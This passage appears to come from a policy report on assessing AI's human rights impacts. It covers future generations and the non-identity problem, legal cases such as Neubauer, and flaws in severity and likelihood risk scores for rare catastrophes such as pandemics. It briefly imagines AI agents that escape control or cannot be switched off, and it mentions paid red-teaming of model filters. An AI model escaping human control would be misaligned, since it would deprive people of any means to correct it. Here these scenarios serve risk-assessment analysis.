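Suppose a government lets AI systems run its economy, courts and police, and protects the systems so well against tampering that nobody can later change their goals. People live comfortably but can never again change how they are governed. Ana, born in 2150, objects. The government's decision clearly seems to have harmed her.

But each person grows from one particular egg and sperm, and if Ana's parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. The government's decision affected where people worked, whom they met and when they had children. After more than a century of such changes, probably nobody born in 2150 would have existed under the other policy. As long as Ana's life is worth living, she can't say that the decision made her worse off, because without it she would never have lived. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.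 Kahane (2015), in *Climate Change and Non-Identity*, explains how it applies to climate policy, where the people who suffer from a failure to act may owe their existence to that failure.

This case fits poorly with the UN's definition of an adverse impact, under which an action must reduce or remove someone's ability to enjoy their rights. The decision did not reduce Ana's freedom, because she never had more and would not have had more without it. HUDERIA's test of reversibility has the same gap, because Ana had no situation before the impact to which anyone could restore her.

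A lawyer could answer that a right guarantees a minimum and doesn't depend on a comparison. Someone born into slavery has a complaint even if her parents met only because a slaveholder bought them both. Likewise, if everyone is entitled to a say in how their country is governed, Ana lacks something she is entitled to. This is probably the best reply for a rights assessor, but it covers only people who fall below the minimum. It would give nobody a complaint against a policy that left everyone in 2150 much poorer but kept all their rights secure.

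Berkey (2016), in *Human rights, harm, and climate change mitigation*, argues that several attempts to base climate duties on rights or harm alone fail, some because they cannot support a strong enough duty and others because they have implausible implications in other cases. He concludes that impersonal reasons, which don't depend on the effect on any particular person, must play a prominent part. One such reason would be that a world of free people is better than a world of unfree people, whoever they turn out to be. Davidson (2008), in *Wrongful Harm to Future Generations*, accepts that nobody has satisfactorily solved the non-identity problem, but thinks the unresolved conflict between theory and intuition justifies a precautionary approach.

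An assessor can mostly ignore the problem for hazards in the near future. Nearly everyone a pandemic in 2030 would kill is already alive and would otherwise go on living.

### When nobody is born

If humanity dies out in 2100, Ana will never exist. The reply about minimum rights does not cover this case, because it applies only when a person falls below the minimum.

A rights assessor can still record the deaths of everyone alive at the time, but that count would be almost the same for extinction as for a disaster that few people survive. If a pandemic killed 99.9% of today's population, about 8 million people would be left. Their deaths would add only 0.1% to the toll, although on Parfit's view the resulting extinction would be by far the greatest part of the loss.

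Some philosophers don't think this is a mistake. They hold that a life that never begins is not a loss to anyone, so extinction is bad only for the people who die or whose lives it disrupts. Even on this view, extinction would take more from living people than their lives. A child who is already alive, for example, has an interest in being able to raise children of her own in decent conditions. An assessor can record this interest without attributing rights to the unborn, though it accounts for only a small part of the loss Parfit had in mind.

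In *Human rights and climate risks for future generations*, Herrler (2022) argues that ethics requires people to prevent conditions that threaten the existence of future generations, but he separates this from the question of how far human rights language can express it. He thinks such language can at least support giving the risks more consideration and creating institutions to represent future people. UNESCO's 1997 declaration on future generations instead uses the language of responsibilities. It calls on present generations to strive to ensure that humankind continues, a responsibility that makes sense even if nobody holds a matching right.

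An assessor could avoid settling the philosophical dispute by listing expected deaths and lost future generations separately. A reader who gives no weight to lost future generations could then still use the figure for expected deaths.

### The Maastricht Principles

A group of human rights experts adopted the *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023) in February 2023. The Principles treat future generations as holders of rights. The signatories include current and former members of UN treaty bodies, but the Principles are not a treaty. The drafters present them partly as a statement of existing law and partly as a "progressive interpretation and development" of it. The *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues, 2025), a separate document of about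 250 pages, gives the legal sources.

One of the main arguments for counting future generations as affected parties is that no human rights instrument limits rights to the present. But silence about time is weak evidence that those instruments were meant to include people who don't yet exist. A sceptic could also point to Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which says that all human beings are *born* free and equal.

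The Principles would require much more of AI developers than existing assessment forms do. Governments would have to make companies and public bodies explicitly assess effects on the rights of future generations. The listed violations include developing biological weapons and developing AI systems that threaten future people's full enjoyment of their rights. Where there are reasonable grounds for concern, whoever wants to go ahead bears the burden of proof, which grows with the "scale, scope, and irremediability" of the threat. These are the three components of severity and don't include likelihood. However, governments have to protect future generations only against "substantial risks" from companies, and the Principles don't specify whether a one-in-a-million risk is substantial.

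The Principles also describe discounting as a form of discrimination. Economists often give a future harm less weight the later it occurs. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a million deaths a century from now would count as about 52,000 deaths today, while an assessor who followed the Principles would count all one million.

Their definition of future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist" excludes the people whom extinction would prevent from existing. Under a literal reading, a disaster that left a few thousand survivors in misery could infringe the rights of all their descendants, while one that left no survivors would infringe no future generation's rights. The drafters surely didn't intend this, since they call for strong precaution when conduct threatens the Earth's ability to sustain human life and describe each generation as a trustee for later ones. A lawyer could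 base a duty to prevent extinction on those passages, but still couldn't identify a future person whose rights extinction would infringe.

### Stephen Humphreys and his critics

Stephen Humphreys, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, argues in *Against future generations* (2022) that appeals to the unborn in climate debates let people neglect urgent responsibilities to those alive today while seeming to accept responsibility for an abstract future. In *The protection of future generations as a key to transform international law*, Carrillo-Santarelli and Seatzu (2024) describe a related worry that rich countries could exploit a vague commitment to future people and undermine the fairness it is meant to promote. Jones (2025), in *No Future for Future Generations*, objects that international environmental law envisages only some humans as future generations.

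*In Defence of Future Generations* (Wewerinke-Singh, Garg and Agarwalla, 2023) replies that Humphreys takes too narrow a view of the debate. It draws on indigenous law and environmental cases to argue that concern for future generations can help reshape international law around justice and solidarity. It also calls for scholars to work with frontline communities so that the discussion stays connected to real experience. Wewerinke-Singh helped draft the Maastricht Principles. Humphreys answered his critics in *Taking future generations seriously* (2023).

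His criticism resembles digital rights groups' complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. It would apply well to an AI company that excused its treatment of workers by citing the medicines its models might discover for people in 2150. Under the Maastricht Principles, restrictions meant to protect future generations must not impair the human rights of present ones, which guards against a similar abuse by governments.

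The criticism has less force against precautions that prevent extinction. Climate policy often requires people to make sacrifices now to benefit others much later, whereas a safeguard that stops an engineered pandemic would first protect people who are already alive.

### Neubauer and the carbon budget

In *Neubauer*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court protected the future mainly through the rights of people who already exist. The climate activist Luisa Neubauer and other complainants challenged a 2019 law that required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 but set no annual limits for later years.

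The Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) summarises the reasoning. A limit on warming implies a limited budget of carbon dioxide, and almost everything people do still produces emissions. If Germany used up most of its budget by 2030, the state would have to restrict people's lives drastically afterwards. Winter's *The Intergenerational Effect of Fundamental Rights* (2021) reports that an expert council put Germany's budget from 2020 at 6.7 gigatonnes, of which less than one gigatonne would remain after 2030. The Court held that the law already endangered the complainants' future freedom and gave parliament until the end of 2022 to specify how the targets would continue.

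The Court treated future generations differently. It said that the right to life and health can create an "objective duty to protect future generations". Such a duty binds the state without giving any individual a matching right. Bodle and Sina (2021) explain in *The German Federal Constitutional Court's decision on the Climate Change Act* that the right itself belongs to people alive now, for as long as they live.

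That still covers a long time. Someone who was 15 in 2021 could live into the 2090s, so an assessor could use the same reasoning for loss of control without mentioning anyone unborn. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) rejected the argument that a risk of future harm can't violate rights in the present, particularly where "a course of events, once embarked upon, can no longer be corrected". That description also fits AI systems that nobody can switch off. The Court also said that legislators must take account of even mere indications of serious or irreversible environmental damage if those indications are reliable enough. By contrast, a case that residents of Tahiti brought to the UN Human Rights Committee against nuclear testing failed, partly because scientists disagreed about the risks.

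But the judges could compare the German law with an estimated emissions budget, whereas nobody has calculated how much control people can hand over to AI systems before they can no longer take it back. The emissions were also practically certain, because the law permitted them. A court might be much less willing to find that a small chance of losing control already restricts anyone's freedom.

The objective duty contributed little to the outcome, because the Court left parliament wide discretion over how to protect life and health and found no breach. It also held that two environmental associations had no standing to complain on nature's behalf. The successful complainants won on the basis of their own future freedom. Neubauer and others have since returned to court with Greenpeace, Germanwatch and 55,000 citizens, arguing that German policy no longer complies with the ruling, according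 to International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)*.

### Trustees of humanity

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on what international law requires states to do about climate change for present and future generations. In its July 2025 opinion, the court called present generations "trustees of humanity" who must pass on dignified living conditions. However, it treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting other rules, and said this principle could not displace those rules or exceed their limits. The court also said that governments need to give "due regard" to the interests of future generations when they make and carry out climate policy.

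Lawrence (2026), in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations*, criticises the judges for not deciding whether states owe future generations anything. Only the Court's vice-president, Julia Sebutinde, addressed the question, concluding in a separate opinion that they do. Lawrence also fears that a government could satisfy the requirement of due regard just by saying it had considered the future. An AI developer could do the same with one sentence in a risk report.

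Lawrence reports that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had gone further earlier that month. It identified an emerging trend towards recognising future generations as rights-holders and cited the Maastricht Principles. It also described humanity as "a moral and legal community that endures over time". This idea suits extinction better than a list of individuals does, because an existing community can lose its future even if its future members never exist. But the court did not make clear whether anyone could bring a claim on behalf of future generations.

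In its Swiss climate case, the European Court of Human Rights made it easier for an association to sue, partly because future people can't take part in today's decisions.

### How far ahead an assessor should look

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act covers how long a deployer will use a system, which gives little indication of how long the system's effects will last. In HUDERIA, the Council of Europe goes further and tells assessors to consider effects on "present and future potentially affected persons", but it doesn't specify a number of years.

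An assessor could read "future affected persons" to mean only people who are alive today and will be affected later, such as those who will claim benefits next year. Another assessor could read it to include everyone born in 2150. The guidance would be clearer if it mentioned people who have not yet been born.

A fixed number of years would make assessments easier to compare, but could also mislead. The number can be especially important when software guides the assessment. In the Alan Turing Institute's original proposal for the Council, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a questionnaire automatically generates a report that directs the team to its next steps. If a similar questionnaire offered time brackets, the bracket chosen could determine how thoroughly the team examined a hazard.

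A bracket of 10 to 20 years for effects on the next generation would suit a school admissions program whose mistakes still affect children when they are adults. At 100 million births a year, it would include up to two billion people who are not yet born, but that is only 0.2% of the births in the 10,000-year example. A team might also choose the bracket because it expected a catastrophe within 20 years, without considering that the effects would be permanent. The form should therefore have separate questions for when a harm might begin and when it would end.

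Assessors gain little from looking a century ahead for most AI systems, because nobody can predict how a hiring program, for example, will affect people that far in the future. They can say something useful about the distant future only if an outcome would persist by its nature, as extinction would. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether people could undo the harm than to require a forecast for a particular year.

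### Speaking for people who do not exist

Assessors normally consult affected people, but they cannot consult future generations. The Maastricht Principles call for future generations to be represented, including through guardians, commissioners and designated seats in parliament. A legislature could also create a duty like the one the German court described, which protects the future without giving anyone a matching right.

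The table shows what three substitutes could add to an assessment form. The entries are invented and concern an AI agent that a company wants to put in charge of a national power grid.

| Substitute | New line on the form | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy who speaks for future people | What did the proxy object to, and what did the company change? | Engineers would forget how to run the grid by hand, so the company will keep training them |
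| An independent commissioner | What did the commissioner recommend, and did the company comply? | Delay the launch until outsiders have shut down the agent in a test; the company complied |
| A duty without a rights-holder | Could the system contribute to a loss that nobody could reverse? | Yes, if the grid stops working without the agent; engineers have tested manual operation in two of nine regions |

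A proxy for future people can be most helpful where their interests are easy to guess. People alive in 2150 will need food and safety, and will probably want some say in how they are governed. Beyond that, two honest proxies could disagree. One might want rapid AI development for new medicines, while the other might want a long pause. Future people can't dismiss a proxy who misjudges their interests, and a company that appoints its own proxy could choose someone likely to agree with it.

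Lawrence suggests that the International Court of Justice could have let organisations submit briefs on behalf of future generations. A regulator could likewise accept outside submissions on a developer's risk report, so the company would not choose the only proxy. Children could also take part. The Maastricht Principles give them special weight because they are closest in time to future generations, and unlike a proxy, they can describe their own interests.

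A commissioner would be more independent of the company and could compare many assessments. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner who reviews the work of public bodies and makes recommendations. The bodies must publish a response. A commissioner for AI would also need technical staff and access to confidential test results. The post could be vulnerable to political change. Hungary's parliament created a separate commissioner for future generations and later merged the office into a general ombudsman's office.

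Neither would solve the problem of extinction, because if humanity died out, the proxy would have represented nobody. But a developer can breach a duty not to cause an irreversible loss even if no future person ever exists to complain. *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"*, which argues that nobody can identify the holders of future people's rights, points out that constitutions already contain state duties that can protect the future without such rights. English charity law has long enforced similar duties. The Attorney General can act against trustees who misuse the funds of a charity for preserving old buildings, although no individual has a right to the money.

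The duty would need a limit based on likelihood. Almost any powerful AI system could conceivably contribute to an irreversible loss, so without that limit a developer would nearly always have to answer yes.

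## Whether severity and likelihood scores can register rare catastrophes

One way to set a limit based on likelihood is to score each harm for severity and likelihood, combine the scores, and address the harms with the highest totals first. This lets a team compare dozens of harms on one page, but it works much less well for a one-in-a-million chance of mass death.

### Adding up a risk index

The Alan Turing Institute's original HUDERIA proposal contains a detailed scoring system of this kind. In the scheme that Leslie and colleagues designed, a project team fills in a questionnaire that includes forty statements about possible harms, and a formula turns the answers into a number for each harm:

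risk index number = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

| Component | Lowest score | | | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 1: moderate or minor | 2: serious | 3: critical | 4: catastrophic |
| People affected | 0.5: up to 10,000 | 1: up to 100,000 | 1.5: up to 1 million | 2: over 1 million |
| Likelihood | 1: unlikely | 2: possible | 3: likely | 4: very likely |

A total of 5 or less is a low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. "Catastrophic" has a broader meaning here than in everyday speech, covering both harm to the biosphere and anything that deprives people of their lives or liberty.

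The table applies the formula to four invented cases. One is the biology tool described earlier, which predicts how a virus could evade immunity.

| Harm | Gravity | People | Likelihood | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bail program used on 9,000 defendants gets some of them wrongly jailed | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 | High |
| A frontier model used by millions helps someone start a pandemic | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | High |
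| A music app with 3 million users causes them a minor loss of privacy | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | High |
| A biology tool with 200 users helps someone start a pandemic | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 | Moderate |

The bail program ranks above the frontier model, which is right only if the pandemic is unlikely enough. Suppose the pandemic would kill a million people. If its chance is one in a billion a year, the expected loss is one death every thousand years, and the team should start with the bail program. If the chance is one in a thousand a year, the expected loss is a thousand deaths a year, and the ranking is hard to defend. The frontier model scores 7 in both cases. It also ties with the music app, which makes sense only if a pandemic is extraordinarily unlikely.

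No harm rated "unlikely" can score more than 7, so none can reach the top band, "very high". The general advice for high and very high risks is nearly the same, but only the instructions for very high risks cover the possibility that a risk is unacceptable and impossible to reduce enough.

### Why the pandemic scores so low

The first cause is the definition of "unlikely", which covers harms whose probability is "low, improbable, or highly improbable". The category has no lower limit, so a 1-in-50 chance and a 1-in-a-billion chance both get one point.

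The scale for people has the opposite problem, because its top class starts at one million and has no upper limit. Each earlier class is ten times larger than the one before and adds half a point. If the scale continued this way, 8 billion people would get 3.5 points, and the frontier model would score 8.5, which is very high. It would still score 8.5 even if the chance of a pandemic were one in a billion. A designer who extended only this scale would therefore overrate the remotest harms.

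The number of people also describes the system's reach, not the size of the harm. The team estimates once how many people the system would affect, directly or indirectly, in a scenario where it "optimally scales", and the formula uses that figure for every harm. This is why the biology tool scores lower than the music app. A careful assessor could count everyone as indirectly affected by a tool that might start a pandemic, which would raise its total to 7. But this would also add two points to each of the tool's other harms, including a software fault that wasted an afternoon for its 200 users.

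Risk analysts usually multiply severity by likelihood. Leslie and colleagues add the scores instead because they regard the categories as roughly logarithmic, with each step up representing multiplication by some factor. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities, but this shortcut is reasonable only if a point represents the same factor on every scale.

A tenfold rise in the number of people affected adds half a point, so the total would track expected harm only if a full point of likelihood represented a hundredfold rise in probability. If "very likely" means almost certain, "likely" would then mean about 1 in 100, "possible" 1 in 10,000 and "unlikely" one in a million. Yet the proposal describes a likely harm as one that will probably occur. Leslie and colleagues say they deliberately gave gravity and likelihood double weight because these matter more than the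 number of people. This is a defensible judgement about priorities, but it means the total doesn't track expected harm.

The formula is also easy to misapply. Leslie and colleagues say that a likely, serious harm from a system affecting up to 10,000 people is rated high risk, and they use this example to show that the bands are cautious. But their formula gives it a score of 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate risk.

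### Safeguards around the index

Leslie and colleagues knew that such scales are crude and built in several protections. One requires the assessing team to score gravity by the worst case, following the precautionary principle. A model that might help start a pandemic therefore gets four points even if most attempts would fail. But a delivery robot that might run over one pedestrian also gets four, so this rule doesn't distinguish mass death from a single death.

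Expert confirmation is more useful. If a harm scores moderate or high despite being rated unlikely, the team should consult experts and stakeholders to confirm that its probability is low. This step would apply to both pandemics in the table, and it could bring a biologist into a project that had none. But the biologist would only have to confirm the rating of "unlikely", and could honestly do so while putting the chance at one in a thousand, which would leave the score unchanged.

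Some answers identify a "prohibitive" risk factor, which means the team should stop and take precautions whatever the total score. Examples include a system with no legal basis and one on the EU's list of banned uses. A frontier model could be legal and still help someone make a pathogen, so neither factor would apply to it.

The proposal also recommends an oversight board and a complete human rights impact assessment if the system could affect more than 100,000 people over at least ten years and the team has rated at least one of a set of harms as "possible" or higher. A popular chatbot would probably qualify because of a more common harm, such as discrimination. The biology tool would probably not, because the team would count 200 users and rate the pandemic unlikely. The questionnaire is inconsistent here, since its message about effects lasting over 60 years recommends the same measures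 without mentioning likelihood.

The best defence of the index is that teams use it only to decide how much work to do next. In the detailed assessment, severity comes first and probability is at most secondary, as UN guidance recommends. A team that got that far would not be bound by the half-point difference between the bail program and the frontier model. Leslie and colleagues respond similarly to general criticisms of risk scoring, saying that they stress-tested the bands and that the results are provisional. This makes a wrong ranking less serious, but teams also use a first filter to decide which harms deserve experts and time.

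### Mantelero's criticism

Mantelero objects to the index mainly because it suits ordinary rights harms badly. Severity can contribute up to six points and likelihood up to four, and he finds no explanation for this ratio beyond the general principle that severity matters more. He also criticises the gravity scale for tying seriousness to duration. It classes every catastrophic harm as irreversible and every serious harm as temporary, although a serious harm can be permanent. This problem would soon arise in assessing loss of control. For example, if people permanently lost the ability to correct the AI running one minor public service, the harm would be lasting but well short of catastrophic.

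He thinks the bands are polarised, with little room for moderate risks. The moderate band is the smallest in the published grid, with 7 of the 36 cells, but the low and very high bands have only 9 each, so this seems a minor fault.

Mantelero's objection to counting people in absolute numbers is more important. Suppose a national health system discriminates against all 5,000 patients with a rare disease. The index puts them in its lowest class, although the harm reaches the whole group. He would instead measure the percentage of the relevant group affected.

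Scoring harm by percentage would help these patients but make catastrophes harder to see, because a harm to all 5,000 patients and a harm to all 8 billion people would both score 100%. An assessor needs both the percentage, to see when a small group bears the whole burden, and the absolute number, to see when a harm could kill millions.

Mantelero proposes replacing the numbers with a four-by-four grid of labels, from low to very high, for each right. Likelihood would combine the probability of harm with the share of the group exposed to it. Severity would combine gravity with the effort needed to reverse the harm. He would not merge the results for different rights, because strong privacy protection can't make up for discrimination. For the frontier model, the entry for the right to life would show a low probability with very high exposure, gravity and effort. A reader would learn more from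 that than from a score of 7. But "low" would still cover everything from one in a hundred to one in a billion, unless the experts who design the grid defined it more narrowly.

The Council of Europe's adopted text lets the authorities or the project team choose between formulas, matrices and qualitative methods, so the argument remains unsettled. A government could use a scoring system that is worse than the original or much better.

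### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* when they start designing an automated decision system, and again before they put it into use. The current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
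| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultation and safeguards. If the department earns at least 80% of these points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV above that. Higher levels have stricter requirements, such as more peer review and human involvement in decisions.

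Suppose a system has 140 risk points, or 83% of the maximum. With 61 points for safeguards, it stays at Level IV. With 62, it passes the 80% threshold for safeguards and gets a 15% deduction, which lowers its score to 119, or 70%, and moves it to Level III. Mantelero complained that the government offered no evidence for either figure in an earlier version of the assessment, and the current version keeps both.

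The tool does not score likelihood separately. In an older version, likelihood comes in through the wording of the questions, which ask what the effects on rights, health, economic interests and so on "will likely be". Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* uses that version to assess a program that sorts requests to recalculate unemployment benefits, so that officers can close those that won't change anything. The department answered "little to no impact" to each of these questions and got one point per answer. It got eight points for using several data sources and connecting to other computer systems. The program scored 30 in total, which put it at Level I.

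The question is therefore worded in terms of likely effects. This suits the benefits program, where the department says the worst case is that someone doesn't get all the money they're entitled to. But suppose a department put an AI agent in charge of payments, with a one-in-a-million chance that the agent would get out of control and cripple the country's banks. The agent's effects on economic interests "will likely be" small, so the accurate answer leaves out the catastrophe.

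Such a harm could also affect the score in a few other parts of the current tool. The project area covers the risk that someone will exploit the system, and the impact area covers how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. None of these is worth many points. Even a system that scored the full 52 points for impact and none elsewhere would reach only 31% of the maximum, which is Level II, "moderate impact".

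The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so an unknown risk of a rare catastrophe is scored as if it were minimal. Leslie and colleagues instead normally require a team that answers "unsure" to questions about the system's purpose or the duration of its effects to find out before going further.

The rules behind Canada's tool apply to systems that make or support an administrative decision or a related assessment "about a client" (Government of Canada, 2025). The tool was never meant for deciding whether to release a frontier model. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Within those limits, a score that mostly reflects data handling and routine effects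 can be a sensible way to decide which systems need peer review. But a Level I rating does not mean that a system could not contribute to a disaster.

### What Cox found wrong with risk matrices

These problems are much older than AI. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a colour or rating in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox found through mathematical analysis that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

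One reason severity and likelihood scores can miss rare catastrophes is range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of ways to manage risks from general-purpose AI, gives an example matrix that multiplies two scores from 1 to 5. The lowest likelihood class is anything below 1%, and the highest severity class starts at one death or $10 million in damage. A 0.9% chance of a million deaths therefore scores 1 × 5 = 5, and so does a one-in-a-billion chance of a single death, although the first has an expected death toll nine trillion times greater. A moderate problem, rated 3 on both scales, scores 9 and ranks above both.

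Cox also showed that a matrix can put a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a city could lose up to $100 million from each of three hazards. In its matrix, a loss is high if it exceeds $50 million, and a probability is high if it exceeds 50%. A hazard that is high on only one scale is rated medium, and one that is high on neither is rated low.

| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
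|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandalism | 65% | $10 million | Medium | $6.5 million |
| Bridge failure | 10% | $65 million | Medium | $6.5 million |
| Flood | 40% | $35 million | Low | $14 million |

The flood has the lowest rating, even though its expected loss is more than twice that of either of the other risks. Ranking the risks by these ratings is therefore worse than ranking them at random, which would sometimes put the flood first.

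When the more damaging hazards are also the less probable ones, a random ranking is better than the one from a risk matrix, according to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof. AI harms often follow this pattern. For example, chatbots give bad advice every day, but nobody has yet used one to start a pandemic. Whether a particular matrix of AI harms is worse than chance depends on where its designer draws the lines between its categories, so the designer can't assume that a rough ranking is better than none.

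Better design helps somewhat. Cambridge's Winton Centre, which studies how to communicate risk, tested a matrix whose cells get bigger as the risk increases, a shape Britain also used in its 2020 National Risk Register. Members of the public who used the centre's matrix still answered only 11 out of 18 comparison questions correctly, according to the Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*.

Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 problems and concludes that assessors should abandon matrices for fully quantitative methods. Leslie and colleagues, who cite the paper, reply that nobody can reduce human rights risks to a quantified cost-benefit analysis. Both have a point, because an assessor can count deaths but has no unit for humiliation. The case for quantitative methods is therefore much stronger for pandemics than for most harms on a rights assessment form.

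### Scales based on orders of magnitude

The simplest fix is to make each class a fixed multiple of the one before and extend the scale far enough at both ends. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) does this for likelihood by borrowing from system safety engineering. An "occasional" hazard, for example, has a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. But Khlaaf's most severe class starts at a single death, according to *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other dangerous industries. Her scales therefore distinguish rare hazards from common ones better than they distinguish disasters from individual deaths.

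Severity can be just as hard to divide into levels. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used five levels. In a pilot, the top level started at a financial loss of $10 billion, but some AI risks already cost more than that each year. The researchers raised it to $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fell between two levels. They thought agreeing on a proper severity scale would take a separate study.

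An assessor can score deaths without using classes by adding the base-10 logarithms of the annual probability and the number of deaths. A total of 0 means one expected death a year, and each extra point means ten times as many. The figures below are invented.

| Hazard | Chance per year | Deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice from a chatbot | Certain | 10 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Pandemic | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | −3 + 6 = 3 |
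| Pandemic | 1 in a million | 1 million | −6 + 6 = 0 |
| Pandemic | 1 in a billion | 1 million | −9 + 6 = −3 |
| Separate accidents | Certain | 8,000 | 0 + 3.9 = 3.9 |
| Extinction | 1 in a million | 8 billion | −6 + 9.9 = 3.9 |

All three pandemics would be "unlikely" under the Turing index, but here their scores are three points apart. A developer whose safeguards made a pandemic a thousand times less likely would see its score improve. The table also illustrates tail risk, a very unlikely outcome whose harm is so large that it can dominate total expected harm. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction outweighs the certain deaths from medical advice by a factor of 800.

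The last two rows have the same total, as did the independent and correlated risks to 8 billion people earlier. An assessor therefore has to report the probability and the death toll alongside the total, as on a frequency-fatality curve.

The formula still needs a probability, and for catastrophic AI hazards that number is a rough judgement. If an expert's estimate could be a thousand times too high or too low, the total could be off by three points in either direction. The assessor should record that range, because a pandemic scored "between −3 and 3" may deserve more research than one scored 0 with confidence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns that its experts were not proven forecasters, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Khlaaf adds that past failures are a poor guide, since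 software fails because of its design, while hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure.

An assessor also can't put a wrongful detention on a scale of deaths without deciding how many detentions equal one death. Many human rights lawyers would refuse to make that decision, with good reason. The logarithmic scale is useful for comparing deadly hazards, but it can't rank the bail program against either pandemic.

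### Giving severity more weight

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* suggests that, because catastrophic AI risks are so uncertain, developers could give more weight to consequences than to likelihood. Doubling gravity in the Turing index would not change the order of the two leading cases, because both have the maximum gravity score. The bail program would score 8 + 0.5 + 3 = 11.5 and the frontier model 8 + 2 + 1 = 11. Doubling the points for people as well would put the frontier model first, by 13 to 12, but the biology tool would then tie with the music app at 10 points each. Extra weight can't account for differences that the scales don't measure.

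An override works better. It might require a full assessment for any system that could contribute to an event killing more than a certain number of people, whatever the system's total score. This resembles the UN's severity-first rule but applies to far fewer harms. The threshold matters because an override for everything the Turing index calls catastrophic would include every system that could kill one person. California's figure of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is one possible threshold.

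The rule would also need a test to exclude far-fetched scenarios, since someone could imagine a way for almost any software to lead to a disaster. An assessor could require a written chain of steps from the system to the deaths, each of which an outside expert considers possible. A biologist, for example, can judge whether a step is possible more reliably than they can estimate how often it will happen, although this judgment doesn't provide a probability.

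*Risk assessment at AGI companies* also mentions replacing likelihood with vulnerability. The assessor would score how well the safeguards would withstand an attack instead of how often attacks will occur. A developer can test this by paying people to try to get past its model's filters, and the score will change if the filters improve. The score won't show whether anyone is trying to make a pathogen, so a regulator with limited staff would still need some estimate of the threat.

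### Taking extreme outcomes out of the ranking

An assessor could also leave extreme outcomes out of the ranking. The form would begin with an unscored question about whether the system could contribute to a single event that kills more than 50 people or to an irreversible loss of control. If the answer is yes, specialists would examine that hazard separately, using scenarios and probability ranges. The ordinary scores would still cover everything else the system does.

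This rule sorts the invented cases sensibly. The frontier model and the biology tool both go to the specialists, however many users they have, while the bail program and the music app stay in the ordinary ranking. Canada's payment agent would also go to the specialists if crippling the banks could kill people or leave officials permanently unable to regain control.

The Turing proposal already treats prohibitive risk factors separately from the total score, and it could have included a lesser category that requires a specialist review without stopping the project. The specialists wouldn't have to score the catastrophe itself. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* notes that ultimate catastrophic risks may be extremely hard to evaluate and suggests that companies could assess the sources of those risks instead. For the biology tool, one source might be its ability to predict which mutations defeat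 a vaccine, and specialists can test that ability.

Whether a risk gets separate handling depends heavily on the answer to one question. A team of vaccine researchers might honestly answer no for a tool they built to save lives, so someone outside the project should check the negative answers as well as the positive ones.

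## What assessors have recorded about general-purpose models

Assessors can rank only the harms they have listed. Published assessments of generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video) show which harms experienced assessors list when a product has no single purpose. A detailed example is BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025). By then, BSR had carried out more than 120 human rights assessments of technology products, processes and operations, including several of generative AI products. Its assessors mention weapons and self-spreading AI systems in a background chapter, but they include neither among the harms they assess.

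### Eighteen harms

BSR drew on background research, its own unpublished assessments from the previous two years, and interviews with people in the industry, researchers and civil society groups. It assessed a whole chain of organisations and people instead of one model: suppliers of training data, developers of foundation models, "downstream" developers who build apps on those models, deployers who offer the apps, and users.

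The assessors list 18 harms in six groups of rights.

| Group of rights | Harms |
|---|---|
| Equality and non-discrimination | Stereotyped outputs; misrepresentation of groups; discrimination in decisions such as hiring; poor performance for some languages and regions |
| Access to information | False outputs; disinformation; a flood of synthetic content |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal data; invasive analysis of people's data; sexual images made without consent |
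| Economic, social and cultural rights | Lost jobs; infringement of intellectual property; help with cyberattacks |
| Bodily integrity | Incitement of violence in society; help with violence or harassment; failures of critical systems |
| Freedom of thought and opinion | Weaker critical thinking; personalised nudging |

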